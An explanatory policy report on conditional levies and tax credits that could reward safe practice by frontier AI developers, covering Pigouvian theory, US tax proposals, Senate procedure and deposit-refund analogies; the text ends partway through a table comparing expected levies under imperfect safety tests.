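# Conditional levies on frontier AI developers: could a tax that is waived for safe practice change what they do?

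## How a conditional levy works

A conditional levy is a tax or fee that a company escapes, wholly or partly, by meeting a stated condition. Suppose a law charges every company that trains very large AI models 2% of its yearly revenue, but waives the charge if the company's newest model has passed an outside safety test. A developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion can either pay $200 million and carry on as before, or do the work needed to pass the test and pay nothing. A company that cares only about profit will do the work if it costs $50 million, but will pay the levy if the work costs $500 million or delays a product for months while a rival sells its own.

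A levy is any compulsory payment to a public body or to a fund set up by law, whether the law calls it a tax, charge, fee or contribution. No country appears to have a conditional levy for AI safety.

### The economic idea

The case for such a levy starts with externalities, which are harms that an activity does to people who are not party to it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of ways to tax the industry, traces the idea of a corrective tax to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used factory smoke as an example in 1920. The factory and its customers agree on a price, but the neighbours who breathe the smoke have no say in it. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that the activity does to others. If each tonne of output does $30 of damage to the neighbours, a tax of $30 a tonne makes the owner bear the cost of that damage. The owner will then clean up wherever doing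 so costs less than $30 a tonne, and pay the tax where it costs more.

A conditional levy is cruder, because what a company owes depends on whether it has met the condition, not on how much harm it does. The relief can be a conditional exemption, where a company that meets the condition never pays, or a refund, where it pays first and gets the money back once it has shown that it qualifies. The choice matters when the evidence is slow to arrive, because a refund leaves the company without the money in the meantime, while an exemption leaves the treasury without it.

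A conditional levy is related to a risk-based premium, an insurance price that rises with the insurer's estimate of the customer's risk. A driver with three crashes, for example, pays more than a driver with none. When a law requires companies to pay such a premium into a public fund, the premium is a levy.

### How it differs from a fine, a subsidy and a licence

A fine punishes a breach of the law, and the authority that imposes it can usually also order the company to stop, whereas a company that pays a conditional levy has broken no law and may go on as before. Faivre and Cen see this as a strength of taxes in general when a government wants to reduce some conduct but not ban it, and as a weakness because firms may come to treat the payment as a fee for carrying on. They consider the weakness most pressing where no payment can undo the harm, as with unsafe AI development.

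A subsidy rewards good conduct with public money. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for AI security research, so a company spending $100 million would cut its tax bill by $25 million. To qualify, it would have to spend more than it did the year before and publish its findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). A $200 million prize for passing a test and a $200 million levy on failing it give a company the same financial reason to pass. But the prize costs taxpayers more with every company that passes, while the levy costs them nothing and makes unsafe development less profitable. The prize is easier to get through a legislature that fears holding back its own industry. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues for such rewards over mandates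 and penalties.

A licence is the strictest of these tools, since it forbids the activity until the company has met the condition. The developer in the opening example could not release its model under a licence, but could do so under a levy by paying $200 million. A government that believes a failed test means a real chance of catastrophe should want the licence. The levy makes more sense when the test is only a rough guide to danger, because a wrong result costs the company money rather than shutting it down.

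### The five choices in any design

The tax base is the quantity on which the law calculates the levy, and for AI companies there are four main candidates.

Compute, the computing power that a company uses to train or run its models, can be counted in individual arithmetic operations. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists a charge on each company's count as one possible Pigouvian tax. Compute is the tax base most closely tied to building a powerful model, but it rises with harmless work as well as dangerous work.

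Developers meter and sell the use of their models in tokens, units of text that are each roughly a short word or part of one. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, give the example of a 10% tax, under which an AI company would owe 10 cents on a $1 token bill. They note that the same sentence yields different token counts in different models and languages, and that companies can misreport the totals. A larger gap for safety, which Faivre and Cen point out, is that a charge on tokens sold misses the training of new models. A developer that kept its most dangerous model for its own use would owe nothing on it.

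Revenue is what customers pay, before costs. A company can owe a levy on revenue even when it makes no profit, but in a large conglomerate someone has to decide which sales count as AI sales.

Profit is a weak tax base for young companies. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax in the United States. A tax credit would also be worth little to them unless the law paid it out in cash or let them save it for later years. Whether a company counts as profitable also depends on the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares, calls the company profitable. He cites a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and attributes a reported loss of $80 billion to a revaluation of the company's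 notes as its shares rose.

The law has to specify who pays the levy as well as the tax base. Faivre and Cen ask whether a firm that only adapts someone else's model is a developer, and they warn that firms will restructure to avoid any cutoff in model size or computing power.

The rate is the charge per unit of the base, either a fixed sum or a percentage. A Pigouvian rate is set according to the harm. The rate of a conditional levy only has to be high enough that the bill a company avoids exceeds its cost of meeting the condition, including the cost of delay. Developers may try to pass the charge on to customers. Faivre and Cen observe that this can help a corrective tax, since higher prices reduce demand for the harmful activity. A conditional levy adds further pressure, because a developer that did not meet the condition would have to raise its prices while competing with rivals that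 met it and owe nothing.

The condition is what the payer must do or show to avoid the levy. It might be passing a test, holding a certificate, spending a set amount on safety, or hitting a target such as a maximum number of serious incidents. Small differences in wording can lead to quite different conduct. Faivre and Cen illustrate this with a tax break for AI firms that pay the writers and artists whose work they train on. Firms will sign a few large licensing deals if the break depends on the total sum paid, but make many small payments if it depends on the number of people paid. Faivre and Cen also consider exemptions for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, which is the closest their survey comes to a conditional levy on AI. They caution that firms may pass the formal test while the underlying risk hardly changes.

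The certifier decides whether the company has met the condition. Faivre and Cen find taxation attractive partly because governments already have auditors who can check a tax return. Those auditors can verify revenue, but they aren't trained to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so a conditional levy needs a second kind of inspector. Private firms may fill that role. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. Each company will also choose its own auditor, which would seem much more worrying if the auditor's verdict were worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the company.

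The last choice is how to spend the money. It can go into the general budget, or the law can reserve it for a purpose such as safety research, public oversight or help for people harmed by AI. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an American bill that would spend the proceeds of a token tax on housing, infrastructure and care. Even a low rate could pay for substantial oversight. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 1% of which is $168 million. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million for all of fiscal year 2026 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models. But a conditional levy that worked perfectly would raise nothing, because every company would meet the condition. An inspectorate funded by the levy would lose its budget as developers improved,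 so it needs a separate charge that is never waived, or money from general taxation.

### Who would pay, and why they may do too little

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, or models close to them. Irwin and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (now part of SpaceX) in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. These few companies are split between two rival countries, so a levy in either country would not cover all the competitors.

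A levy can make frontier AI developers safer only if they now do less for safety than they could. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) estimates that for every dollar AI labs put into safety, they put tens to hundreds of dollars into capability. The ratio alone is weak evidence that they could do more, since safety work might be cheaper. The stronger argument is that a developer keeps the revenue from a more capable model, but if someone uses that model to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients.

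Developers would bear some of the harm themselves. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its models may develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and that incidents, new regulation or damage to its reputation could follow, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). A company has reason to guard against these losses even without a levy, but it cannot lose more than it owns. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A developer would not pay for damage beyond what its assets and insurance could cover.

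Competition gives developers even less reason to take care, because each gains by being first and care takes time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra safety research therefore either slows the lab's progress or reduces its sales. In one of his simulations, moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 25% to 14%. The lab gives up the sales, but nearly everyone who benefits is outside it.

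There are signs of this pressure in practice. The ARI memo cites reports that OpenAI rushed the safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model in 2024 to keep its market advantage, and says that an internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's own limit for harmful persuasion. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* says investors may come to see Anthropic as slow and too safe if OpenAI releases a stronger model. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes the risks more acute. Karpf (2026) agrees on this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, despite thinking that Amodei should have far less power over the matter.

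Competitive pressure does not rule out voluntary action. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus in October that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, but a month later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described voluntary steps the company had taken by itself. A levy should therefore be credited only with changes beyond what developers already do voluntarily.

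### Three designs that are easy to confuse

Evidence about levies and safety covers three different arrangements, and a result for one does not necessarily apply to the others. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm to outsiders, and a developer can cut its yearly chance of causing one from 4% to 3%, and then to 2%. The expected yearly harm, which is the probability times the damage, falls from $400 million to $300 million and then to $200 million.

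If the developer pays for the harm, each step saves it $100 million in tax, and it will take every step that costs less than that. If it pays a flat levy unless its risk is 3% or lower, the first step, to 3%, saves the whole levy, and the second, to 2%, saves nothing. The levy gives another developer, which starts at 10% and sees no affordable way to reach 3%, no reason to improve. If the developer pays a premium that follows its risk, both steps save money, provided that the insurer can distinguish a 3% risk from a 2% risk.

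| Design | What decides the bill | What someone has to measure | Where the incentive runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the harm | The damage, or an estimate of it | The size of the harm | Where more care costs more than the harm it prevents |
| Pay unless you meet a target | Whether the company meets the condition | Performance against one line | At the target, and for companies too far away to reach it |
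| Pay a premium that follows your risk | The insurer's estimate | Differences in risk between companies | Where the insurer can no longer see a difference |

The probability of an AI catastrophe and the damage it would cause are both largely guesswork, which is a strong objection to the first design and a problem for the third. A target is easier to administer because the certifier only has to decide whether the developer has met it, but this is useful only if the target is related to the risk.

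### Why the evidence is indirect

No AI safety levy is in operation, so there are no results to examine. Introducing one would not quickly show whether it works. There are too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison, and the accidents that matter most have not happened, so years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the levy had helped.

The remaining evidence comes from related subjects. Proposals to tax AI companies or reward safety work show what their designers intend, and economic theory shows when a charge on a poorly measured risk should work. Field studies record how firms in other industries responded when they could escape a levy by meeting a target. Research on AI testing bears on whether a safety test could be reliable enough to determine a tax bill, and studies of insurance on whether premiums make customers more careful. Australia's new levy on technology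 platforms that lack deals with news publishers resembles the AI idea in form but not in purpose. Past experience with multinational companies and their home governments shows how companies avoid such charges and how governments retaliate, and formal models of competing developers address how a levy might affect a race between them.

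## Proposals to tax AI companies and to reward safety work

Members of Congress proposed several taxes on the AI industry in 2026, but none would charge a developer less for being safer. The proposals that reward safety mostly offer tax credits or protection from lawsuits, so a developer that ignores them owes nothing extra. In 2025, two law professors proposed the plan closest to a conditional levy, but the summary of their final article omits the penalties that made it resemble one.

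### The 2026 tax proposals

The longest list is Ramzanali's, with 34 possible taxes. Ten would fall on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on employers that automate. The other five are general reforms, such as a wealth tax. Several target particular harms, such as emissions, surveillance and layoffs, but none depends on how safe a model is.

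Plans in Congress follow the same pattern. Osmonbekov describes the token tax bill and Senator Bernie Sanders's tax on company shares. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* covers a bill to tax data centres' electricity, and Tax Foundation's *AI Tax Policy* covers Senator Mark Kelly's proposed fund.

| Proposal | Tax base and rate | What would change the amount owed | Stage reached |
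|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax bill (Casar, Jacobs and Foushee) | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever yields more | Rates rise as national unemployment climbs above 5% | Introduced in the House |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | One-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, paid in shares | Nothing the companies do afterwards | Introduced in the Senate |
| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (Salinas) | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Electricity use | Introduced in the House |
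| AI Horizon Fund (Kelly) | Possibly AI profits or revenue | Not specified | Policy plan |

The token tax bill comes closest to a variable levy, but its rate depends on national unemployment, which no single developer controls. A company that stopped selling tools that replace workers would barely affect that figure, so it would face the same rate as a rival that kept selling them. The Salinas bill would charge a data centre drawing one gigawatt all year about $88 million, whether it was training a dangerous model or testing one for faults.

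A lecture published by Marquette Law School (2025) distinguishes taxes meant to raise revenue from taxes meant to regulate. Most of the 2026 proposals are meant to raise revenue, and their designs reflect that purpose. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, for instance, defends the tax on shares as a way to fund income support for workers and to make companies pay for data they took without consent.

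Critics of AI taxes mostly argue against unconditional levies. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax heavy enough to slow AI sharply would shrink its own base, and that one that raised a lot of money would probably slow AI very little. Brookings' *Future tax policy* opposes taxes on compute because they would discourage companies from building data centres. A conditional levy would not need to slow AI, because a developer that met the condition could train as much as it liked and owe nothing.

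None of these federal bills has become law. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that the dozens of AI bills before Congress in June had little momentum. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Many plans are still too vague to assess. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, who proposed a token tax of "a fraction of a cent" without giving a figure. States have gone further. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their tax breaks for data centres or attach conditions to them.

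### Harms that suit a tax badly

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to move money to the people AI leaves worse off, and to fund oversight. They would tax close to the customer when the harm grows with use, as it does with electricity, and close to the developer when the harm is hard to reverse, as with the unrestricted release of a powerful model without safeguards.

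In their view, privacy loss and discrimination may not be suitable for taxation. A company that can pay a set price for each violation may treat violations like any other business cost. The victim's loss may also be so far beyond any feasible payment that a tax would trivialise it.

Catastrophic risk seems to raise the same objections even more strongly, yet Faivre and Cen do not rule out taxing it. They suggest taxing the unusually high profits of firms that build the largest models. They admit that such a tax would not put a price on any particular harm or separate good uses from bad. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe a little less, but only because the expense would reduce its profits, and spending the same money on advertising would lower its tax just as much.

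A conditional levy avoids part of this difficulty because it puts a price on skipping a test rather than on the deaths that might follow. Faivre and Cen consider a benchmark exemption but do not recommend a rate for it or say who should run the benchmarks.

### Tax credits for safety work

*Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel 2025), a draft by two law professors at the University of Alabama, combines rewards with penalties. Companies would get credits for safety research, and customers would get credits for buying safe AI. Companies that did not comply would face escalating tax penalties, which would fund public safety research. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, the plan includes surcharges for preventable risks, such as deploying a system that causes foreseeable harm to critical infrastructure. A developer could avoid the surcharge by taking care,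 so this part of the plan would work much like a conditional levy.

The summary of the final article, published in 2026, omits escalating penalties and lists only three mechanisms. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel now propose a research credit, incentives for customers, and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers. They say the plan suits a government that wants to win an AI race with China, because the plan can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

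Recapture means the tax authority takes back a benefit it has already given. If it takes back only that benefit, a developer that had claimed $100 million in credits could lose at most $100 million after an accident, whether the accident caused $1 million or $10 billion of damage. A developer that had never claimed credits would lose nothing, so the threat of recapture would be weakest for companies that had done too little safety research to earn any.

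Arbel gives more detail on the customer credit in his essay for AI Frontiers. A business might get a tax credit worth 10% of its spending on tokens bought from a certified provider. A business that spent $1 million a year would save $100,000, and an uncertified provider would have to cut its price by 10% to compete. Certification would cover areas such as resistance to attack and safeguards against misuse, with criteria updated once or twice a year. Narotzki mentions standards from NIST, the US standards agency, or ISO, the international standards body, as possible tests. The customer credit, which is still an academic proposal, would also reach foreign developers that sell in the United States.

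Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of drugs for these diseases won approval in the following decades. He argues that AI labs, like drug companies, have plenty of money and need a reason to spend it differently. He cites OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and, he says, provided 1% to 2%. The comparison probably overstates what a tax credit would achieve alone, because the Act also gave successful drugs seven years of protection from competition. Drug companies also had a regulator to judge whether a treatment worked, while auditors would struggle to distinguish AI safety research from ordinary development.

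Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a more specific plan in *AI Security Tax Incentive*, with a 25% credit for eight kinds of research, from alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values) to data privacy and fairness. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme with advice from NIST and other bodies, and it would end after ten years. A company would have to raise its spending each year, publish its results and maintain a public safety policy. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, adds that the company must state in this policy what it will do if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The listed rules do not require the model to pass a test, so a developer could collect the credit for privacy research while releasing a model that is dangerous in other ways.

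The spending rule could encourage developers to increase their research spending gradually. Suppose a developer spent $100 million on eligible research last year. If it spends $100 million again, it gets no credit. If it spends $101 million and the credit applies to the whole sum, it gets $25.25 million in credit after raising its spending by only $1 million. A company that spent $150 million on one large project would have to spend even more the next year to qualify again, so it might prefer to spread the project over several years.

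Haykel's example also leaves the size of the reward unclear. In it, a fictional developer spends $40 million on eligible research, and 25% of that is $10 million. Haykel describes the $10 million as income on which the developer pays no tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the exemption would save the developer $2.1 million, whereas an ordinary tax credit would save it the full $10 million.

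### What a credit is worth to a company without profits

A developer that owes no income tax would have to save its credit until it does, as the existing federal research credit allows for up to 20 years. At a 10% discount rate, a $25 million credit that the developer could not use for six years would be worth only about $14 million to it today. The credit would be worth even less if the developer doubted that it would ever make a taxable profit.

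Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, transferable or tradeable for companies with losses. A refundable credit, which the government pays in cash, would solve the problem but turn a tax cut into a grant to some of the world's most valuable start-ups. A developer could sell a transferable credit to a profitable company, probably for somewhat less than its face value. Some young companies can already use the research credit against payroll tax, but only if they have less than $5 million in yearly receipts, which rules out frontier developers.

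Without such a change, the credit would mainly help developers that belong to profitable groups, such as Google DeepMind. Even for them, the benefit could be limited. By Ramzanali's figures, Google's parent company, Alphabet, pays an effective federal tax rate of 7.9% and Meta pays 3.6%, because both already use many other tax breaks. Arbel's customer credit largely avoids the problem, because a bank or hospital chain that pays tax could use it immediately even if the developer was losing money. A levy on revenue also avoids it.

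It is uncertain how much more research a usable credit would produce. Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* estimates that the existing credit raises research spending by 8.6% to 34.3%, compared with letting companies deduct the cost immediately. If a lab spends 50 times as much on capability as on safety, which is within Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's range, a 34.3% increase in its safety spending would still leave a ratio of about 37 to one. A more generous credit might do more, but its rules would have to define which costs qualify. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* describes a dispute over whether the existing credit covers computing capacity that a company reserves in someone else's data centre. The same question would arise for a safety credit, because safety research also needs computing power.

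### Protection from lawsuits instead of tax relief

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a reward that involves no tax. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteer and meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims, which are civil suits for injury or loss, over customers' misuse of their models. If a customer used a certified developer's model to steal money from a bank's accounts, the bank could not win damages from the developer for that misuse.

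Ball proposes certifying companies rather than individual models, because developers now change their models almost every week. The certifier could also look at models that a company uses only internally. By contrast, a levy that depended on one test of the newest product could miss both later updates and unreleased models. Several certifiers would compete on cost and method. Developers would have reason to pick the most lenient one, so Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract them.

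The reward in Ball's plan is worth whatever a developer expects to lose in court over misuse, which could be very little if judges tend to blame the customer. A legislature can set a levy at whatever sum it thinks will change behaviour. A mistaken certificate also does more harm under Ball's plan, because it protects a careless developer from lawsuits. Victims lose their claim, and the developer loses one of its reasons to take care. If the same developer wrongly escaped a levy, the treasury would lose revenue, but victims could still sue.

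### Whether a conditional levy could pass by simple majority

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Tax bills can avoid this through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass taxes and spending by simple majority. Faivre and Cen consider this a significant advantage of taxing AI over regulating it in other ways.

Under the procedure's Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects. The Senate's parliamentarian advises on whether the objection is valid, and setting the rule aside takes 60 votes.

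A levy aimed mainly at conduct could fail the Senate's Byrd rule on either ground. If official forecasters expected every developer to meet the condition, they would forecast no revenue. If they forecast a little revenue, opponents could call it incidental to a safety rule. The more effective a levy is expected to be, the weaker the case for passing it by a simple majority. Even a large budget effect is not always enough. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised that a $15 minimum wage broke the Byrd rule, although the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that it would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years.

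The Inflation Reduction Act, which Congress passed through reconciliation in 2022, is a more encouraging precedent. It created a charge on methane from oil and gas facilities, starting at $900 a tonne for emissions above set limits. Facilities that complied with federal methane rules would be exempt once those rules were in force across the country. This conditional levy on conduct survived the Byrd rule. The Act also made many clean energy credits five times larger for projects that met wage and apprenticeship standards. An AI levy would probably have its best chance if it followed this pattern, with a charge that forecasters expected some developers to pay and a condition that relied on existing standards. A section that set up a new certifier and specified how it should test models would be more open to objection.

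A developer could also argue in court that the levy is really a penalty, which Congress cannot impose under its power to tax. The Supreme Court has long accepted taxes that discourage conduct, but in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922) it struck down a tax of 10% of yearly profit on companies that employed children. Companies owed the full amount even for a small breach, only employers who knew the child's age had to pay, and Labor Department officials could inspect the factories. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court upheld a payment by people without health insurance as a tax. The payment cost most people far less than insurance, it applied whether or not they had knowingly done wrong, and the IRS collected it.

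The comparison is awkward for a conditional levy because the insurance payment usually cost less than buying insurance, while a levy has to cost more than meeting the condition if it is to change a developer's behaviour. A charge of 2% of all revenue because one model failed one test would also look rather like the child labour tax. Drafters could reduce the risk by scaling the charge to how far the model fell short and having the IRS collect it.

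The dispute may matter less for AI than it did for insurance, because Congress can also regulate interstate commerce directly. In the insurance case the Court found that this power did not cover people who had declined to buy something, but a company selling AI models across the country is plainly engaged in commerce. If Congress could not impose the charge as a tax, it could probably impose it as a regulatory penalty. The Byrd rule therefore looks like the harder obstacle for a levy that lacks 60 votes.

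### Whether credits are easier to pass than levies

Arbel argues that credits suit a Congress that dislikes regulation, because they don't impose compliance costs or slow development. Congress's actions so far only partly support his argument.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote its proposed AI safety tax credit for the 2025 reconciliation bill and, according to Axios, planned to press Republicans, who controlled both chambers, to include it. *House Reconciliation Bill Would Restore Expensing for Domestic R&D Prospectively* (Skinner and Liskov, 2025) explains that the House version let companies immediately deduct domestic research costs incurred from 2025 to 2029. The final law, signed on 4 July 2025, made that relief permanent for AI research in general, including work on capability, but contained no credit for AI safety.

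Levies have met more open resistance. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that taxing AI would push development abroad. But fellow Republican Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad", and Anthropic's chief executive has argued for a stronger tax policy to deal with the inequality AI may cause. A levy also has an advantage in reconciliation, because its revenue can help pay for the rest of the bill, while a credit adds to the bill's cost.

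The climate measures of 2022 are better evidence for Arbel, since Congress relied far more on credits than on charges. But the 2025 law postponed the methane charge until 2034 and ended several clean energy credits early. A developer deciding whether to build a large safety team would have to consider that a later majority in Congress could remove the reward for building one or the charge for failing to.

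## Economic theory of taxing a risk that is hard to measure

A Pigouvian tax on frontier AI would need an estimate of the expected harm, and plausible estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Economists have studied levies similar to the conditional levy for decades, mostly for pollution. Their models show that these can match an ideal tax when companies cannot fake evidence of good conduct, but are much less effective if careless companies can produce the same evidence.

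### The Pigouvian rule

Suppose a developer spends x dollars a year on safety. Let p(x) be the yearly probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and let D be the damage an accident would do to outsiders. The expected yearly cost to society is x + p(x)D. A developer that bears none of the damage pays only x, so it spends as little as it can. If the government charges it p(x)D, it bears the full cost and will keep spending as long as another dollar on safety reduces the expected damage by more than a dollar.

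Fullerton and Wolverton (2000), in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System*, set the pollution tax at −n·u/λ per unit of waste, where n is the number of people, u is the change in one person's wellbeing when waste rises by a unit, and λ converts wellbeing into dollars. The tax equals everyone's losses from that unit, added up in dollars. If the polluter already bears part of the harm, the government should subtract that part from the tax.

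If an accident that would cost outsiders $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, and the tax should be the same amount. If the chance is 0.01%, the tax should be $100 million, and if it is 1%, the tax should be $10 billion. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. The three taxes would be about 0.15%, 1.5% and 15% of that annual revenue. The lowest would have little effect on the finances of a company that size, but the highest could turn a profit into a loss.

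Errors of this size would lead to bad decisions. Suppose the true chance is 0.1% and a developer can halve it for $200 million a year. The work would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. If the government believes the chance is 0.01%, halving it saves the developer only $50 million in tax, and the developer won't do the work. If the government believes it is 1%, the saving is $5 billion, and the developer would be willing to spend up to ten times what the protection is worth.

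The tax also has to fall when the developer takes more care. A flat charge of $1 billion a year might drive a company out of the business, but it would give a company that stayed no reason to reduce the risk. The government therefore needs to estimate how much each company's care reduces the risk, which is harder than estimating the risk from the whole industry.

### Setting a price or fixing a quantity

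In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman examined when a regulator that is unsure of firms' costs should set a price, such as a tax, and when it should fix a quantity instead. According to the summary in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), he found that fixing a quantity is better when marginal costs are relatively flat, because a small error in the price then causes a large error in what firms do.

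If each extra week of testing before a model's release costs the developer $1 million more than the week before, a tax that is $1 million a week too low shortens testing by one week. If each extra week costs only $100,000 more than the last, the same error shortens testing by ten weeks. The harm this does depends on how quickly the danger rises as testing falls. In the simplest version of Weitzman's model, the advantage of a tax over a fixed quantity is σ²(c − b)/2c², where σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs, c is how steeply marginal cost rises and b is how steeply marginal benefit falls. A tax is therefore better when c is larger than b.

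For a catastrophe, b could be very large. If five weeks of testing would reveal that a model can help someone make a weapon and four weeks would not, the fifth week is worth far more than the sixth. This favours a rule that requires five weeks. A conditional levy is a compromise, since it sets a quantity but lets a developer pay instead of meeting it. This limits the developer's losses if the regulator has badly underestimated the cost of testing, but it also means the developer can pay the levy and skip the fifth week.

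### Companies that cannot pay for the damage

One way to avoid estimating the risk is to wait for an accident and charge the developer for the harm. This works badly if the developer is judgment-proof, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) defines as lacking the assets to compensate victims fully. Such a company takes too little care. The paper tests whether frontier developers could pay damages of about $20 billion, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover, but a $1 trillion accident would be fifty times larger.

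*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the legal economist Steven Shavell's argument about incentives to young companies that sell legal help from AI. The paper describes the problem as a tendency to disregard any liability beyond one's assets. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing the $1 trillion accident. It expects to pay 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million a year, although the expected harm is $1 billion a year. It also gains nothing by making the accident less severe unless it can bring the damage below $100 billion, because any larger accident would still bankrupt it.

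A levy that the government collects every year, before any accident, largely avoids this problem. A developer with $68 billion in revenue can pay $1 billion a year, but it could never pay $1 trillion at once. This is probably the best economic argument for a levy over lawsuits. Unlike lawsuits, though, a levy requires the government to judge in advance how dangerous each company is.

### Charging everyone and refunding those who prove they are safe

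Fullerton and Wolverton use waste disposal to explain how a government can in effect tax harm it doesn't observe. It can't easily tax people for dumping waste at night, because it doesn't see them do it, but it can tax the product when someone buys it and refund the tax when the waste reaches a proper site. If each drum of chemicals does $100 of damage when dumped, a $100 tax with a $100 refund leaves a company that dumps a drum $100 worse off than one that takes it to the site, just as a $100 tax on dumping would.

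Fullerton and Wolverton's proof covers any pollution from production, including emissions into the air. A direct tax on pollution makes firms switch to cleaner methods and raises the price of the product, so people buy less of it. A subsidy for clean methods also makes firms switch, but it lowers the price, so people buy more. Adding a tax on all output reverses that increase in sales. Fullerton and Wolverton show that, at the right rates, the output tax and the subsidy together produce the same outcome as the direct tax.

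*The Case for a Two-Part Instrument* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 1997) describes the first part as a presumptive tax, which the government imposes on the presumption that all production is dirty. It also argues that the two parts together may be easier to enforce and to enact than a Pigouvian tax. The idea has a long record in practice. *Deposit-Refund Systems in Practice and Theory* (2011) lists drinks containers, car batteries, motor oil, tyres and electronics among the products that such schemes cover.

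*Garbage, Recycling, and Illicit Burning or Dumping*, by Fullerton and Kinnaman, finds that if people can burn or dump household waste unseen, a collection fee leads some of them to do so. The best policy in that case is to tax all products and reward every form of proper disposal, including ordinary rubbish collection. A conditional levy on AI has the same structure. The government can't see careless development, so it taxes revenue, which it can see, and refunds the tax to developers that pass a safety test. The refund also makes the developer responsible for supplying evidence. Under a tax on known dangers, a developer that finds a flaw in its own model has a reason to keep quiet, but to get a refund it has to show the certifier enough to qualify.

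Fullerton and Wolverton list several problems with their scheme, and most have a counterpart in AI:

- A generous refund may tempt people to steal other people's waste to claim it. A developer might likewise submit a safer model for testing than the one it sells.
- When an industry produces several pollutants, the tax has to match the worst of them, with a partial refund for the rest. A model that is safe against misuse by hackers but not by weapon makers should therefore get back only part of the levy.
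- In an open economy, the government has to charge imports too, and it may have to withhold the refund on exports. A levy on American developers alone would leave foreign models untaxed.

The biggest difference is that a drum's presence at the proper site proves it was not dumped in a river, whereas a model that passes a test may still be dangerous.

### What an imperfect test is worth to a developer

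Suppose a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue must pay a levy of 2.5% of that revenue, or $425 million a quarter, unless its model passes. Suppose also that a careful developer passes 90% of the time. The value of being careful then depends on how often a careless developer passes.

| | Careless developers pass 30% of the time | Careless developers pass 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected levy if careful | $42.5 million | $42.5 million |
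| Expected levy if careless | $297.5 million | $127.5 million |
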